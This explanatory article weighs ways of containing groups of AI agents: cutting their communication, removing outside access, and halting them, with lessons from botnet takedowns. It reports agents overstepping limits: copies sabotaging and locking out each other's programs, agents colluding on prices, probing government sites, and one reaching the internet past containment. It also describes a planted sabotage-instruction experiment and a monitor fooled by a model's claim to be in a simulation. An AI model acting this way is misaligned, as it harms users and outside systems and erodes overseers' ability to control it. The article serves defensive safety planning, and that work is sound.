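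| How similar the agents are | One success needed, 1,000 isolated agents | Five discoveries needed, 100 pooling agents | Five discoveries needed, 100 isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.996% | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Shared blind spots | 10% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Perfect copies | 1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Similarity among the agents makes the first kind of harm less likely, but when it does happen, many agents succeed. If they share blind spots, about 100 of the 1,000 agents succeed on the vulnerable target. In the second kind, similar agents gain less by pooling, so cutting communication has less effect. The cut makes success about 1,000 times less likely when the agents are independent, about 32 times less likely when they share blind spots, and no less likely when they are perfect copies.

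Similar agents may also find it easier to coordinate without communicating, which the table doesn't cover. A hostile web page that can mislead one copy can probably mislead every copy that reads it, even if the copies pass nothing to each other.

### Hostile instructions and the price of suspicion

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested how far a team can protect itself against hostile messages without cutting communication. They simulated a research laboratory run by seven language-model agents, including a manager, a literature specialist and a robot technician. Every agent could message the others and run code. After the team had started work, an attacker sent one agent an instruction to sabotage the laboratory. The first target was never the manager or the technician.

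The researchers compared a team with no defense to teams with four kinds of defense. Two were written warnings. One told each agent to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told it to alert its teammates. The other two were false memories, which the paper calls vaccines. In one, the agent remembered refusing a hostile request on a different subject, and in the other it also remembered warning its teammates.

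They ran 36 simulations for each combination of five models and five conditions, or 900 in all. In a separate test, they measured how often agents would accept a harmless but unusual request from a teammate. (The paper gives 5,400 trials for this test, but 30 agent histories, five models, five conditions and six requests make 4,500.)

| Defense | Simulations without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
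|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning, with instruction to alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings made agents more suspicious of unusual requests, including harmless ones. One version of GPT-4o resisted every attack with either warning, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the first and 16.7% with the second. GPT-3.5 teams avoided sabotage less often with warnings than without them, and their agents also turned down more harmless requests.

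Still, the trade-off isn't inevitable, because the false memory of alerting others gave the best average protection and had no measurable effect on cooperation. It may have helped the agents tell hostile requests from merely odd ones by giving them an example of a sensible refusal. But its advantage over the warnings was only two or three percentage points, which could be chance. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment covers a single laboratory and 12 hostile instructions. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is a narrow measure of teamwork.

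Peigné and colleagues did not test a communication cut, but their design suggests that a cut would stop the malicious instruction from spreading past the first agent. It would also block every harmless request between agents. The first agent would remain compromised and could still run code. The cut would disable the best of the four defenses, which depended on agents warning each other.

Agents that keep talking face a related problem when each has only part of the information. 冷眸 reports that in Anthropic's experiments, making agents more skeptical led them to suppress correct dissent, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate. No single level of trust solved both problems. An operator might do better to restrict who can send what to whom, for example by letting agents exchange test results but not instructions.

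### Harm without friendly messages

Agents can harm each other's work, or the public, without any friendly communication. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a Python program on a shared machine, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Only one version could be in use at the end. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. When an agent's new program disappeared, the agent assumed that somebody was sabotaging its work.

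The agents began fighting within four hours of noticing one another, according to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). They shut down each other's programs and took away each other's access to the machine.

This conflict came from incompatible orders and a shared machine, and a ban on messages would have changed neither. It might also have kept the agents from resolving the conflict. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, and 新智元 reports that 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents cleaned up what they had done, explained and apologized in notes attached to their code or in shared documents, and asked a human to step in. Isolating each agent in its own environment would have prevented the conflict, but then none of them could have reached the program they had to replace.

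In another experiment, agents competed on price. 冷眸 reports that they reached collusive prices through public signals, without communicating directly. A shop has to show customers its prices, so an operator can't cut this channel without closing the shop. The operator could instead limit what each agent may charge, or have a person set the prices.

### Removing outside access

An operator can try to contain a group of agents by cutting the links between them, restricting their links to the outside world, or stopping them altogether.

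| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting communication | Joint work, pooling and the spread of instructions | Everything an agent can do alone, inside or outside |
| Removing outside access | New effects on outside systems through the network | Cooperation and damage inside the environment |
| Halting the agents | All new actions by those agents | The effects of earlier actions, and any programs that still run elsewhere |

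OpenAI relies heavily on the second measure while training a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with models kept in sealed environments during research. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers. The innermost restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and an outer boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's reason is that it can't rely on a model's training to prevent harm at this stage.

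In October 2026, Anthropic took a similar step by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations after its models had behaved in unintended ways, including on government websites (Twin Cities News Talk, *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues*, 2026). Unlike cutting communication between agents, this directly addresses the harm that a single agent can do. Agents in an offline evaluation can still damage the evaluation, but that is usually easier to repair than damage to somebody else's system.

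Removing outside access also closes a channel between agents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Any other agent with internet access could have read such a post. An operator who disables messages between agents but leaves them connected to the internet has therefore not fully isolated the group.

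Many useful tasks need access to the outside world, so isolation that works for an experiment may be useless for an assistant that has to answer email. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model in their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI then depends less on isolation and more on the model's training, on software that blocks dangerous actions, and on monitoring.

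Outside access, like communication between agents, can be hard to cut completely, and for the same reason. Anthropic thought its cybersecurity exercises were offline. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August.

### Halting the agents

Halting an agent avoids having to find every channel, because an agent that produces no output can't use any of them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built for this. It tracks all of OpenAI's research jobs that run models and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, the models stop too.

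The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that generates the models' output, so a researcher's program doesn't need its own stop function and the agents don't have to receive or obey a message. A stop order sent through the agents' own chat would be much weaker, because a communication cut would block it and a disobedient agent could ignore it.

A fast cutoff is of little use if the decision to use it comes late. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. That is more than 250 times the 35 seconds OpenAI now promises. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch had failed.

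OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, which shows the main drawback of a halt: it stops useful work along with harmful work. Cutting communication is less disruptive when agents mostly work alone, but when they depend on each other, it may disrupt useful work nearly as much as a halt while leaving every agent running.

Software can also halt agents one at a time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This disrupts much less work than stopping a whole group, but it only works if the classifier recognizes the problem. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, the ones that block actions live caught the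 behavior reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

The three measures work well together. An operator who isn't sure what is happening could remove outside access first, then cut the links between agents to keep the problem from spreading, and halt everything if the cause isn't clear within a few minutes. If halting is quick and the work can wait, the operator could halt first and investigate afterwards.

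### What botnet takedowns leave behind

Police forces have some experience of cutting the links in large groups of machines from taking down *botnets*. These are networks of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, often without the owners' knowledge. To take one down, the authorities usually seize or redirect the servers that send the commands.

In April 2011, the US Department of Justice announced an operation to cut criminals off from a botnet called Coreflood, which stole passwords and financial information. The authorities replaced its command servers with one of their own. When infected computers in the United States contacted the new server for commands, it sent a command to stop the malicious software. The criminals lost control of those machines, but the software stayed on them and started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server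 had to repeat the command until the owners had removed the infection.

The operation against the Qakbot botnet in August 2023 went further. The Justice Department said that the FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers and redirected the botnet's traffic to FBI servers, which sent the computers a command to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot. The program didn't remove other malicious software already on the machines.

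Botnets are in some ways easier to contain by cutting communication than groups of AI agents are. Most infected computers wait for orders, so losing the command server stops much of what they do. A language-model agent that already has a goal and the tools to pursue it doesn't need another order. Disconnecting an agent, like disconnecting an infected computer, also doesn't clean it. Each agent keeps its instructions, notes, passwords and any programs it has started, and some of those programs may keep running even after the agent halts.

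### Questions for the operator

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should write structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. An operator who wants such a document to rely on a communication cut would have to answer at least these questions:

1. **Could one agent cause the harm alone?** If so, the operator needs to limit what each agent can do or how many agents run. Experiments that measure only team scores won't answer this, so somebody has to test single agents with the same tools and enough time.
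2. **Which channels remain?** Besides chat, the list includes shared files, common machines, public websites, a coordinator and the people who pass on agents' work. Capable agents should try to get around the cut before anyone trusts it.
3. **What did the agents share before the cut?** A plan, a password or a hostile instruction that has already reached every member will still be there afterwards.
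4. **How similar are the agents?** The failures of copies are not independent, so multiplying small probabilities together can give a badly misleading answer.
5. **Which safeguards use the same links?** Reviewers, alarms and stop orders may all travel through the channel that the operator is about to close. Monitoring and the power to halt need a separate route.
6. **How soon would anyone notice that the cut had failed, and who could act?** In OpenAI's September incident, detection took minutes and stopping the job took hours. The person on duty needs the authority to halt the agents and a switch that somebody has recently tested.
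7. **What happens when the links come back?** The agents may have conflicting work to merge, as GitHub's databases did, and one compromised agent could pass its instructions to the rest. The operator has to decide what to inspect or delete before reconnecting them.
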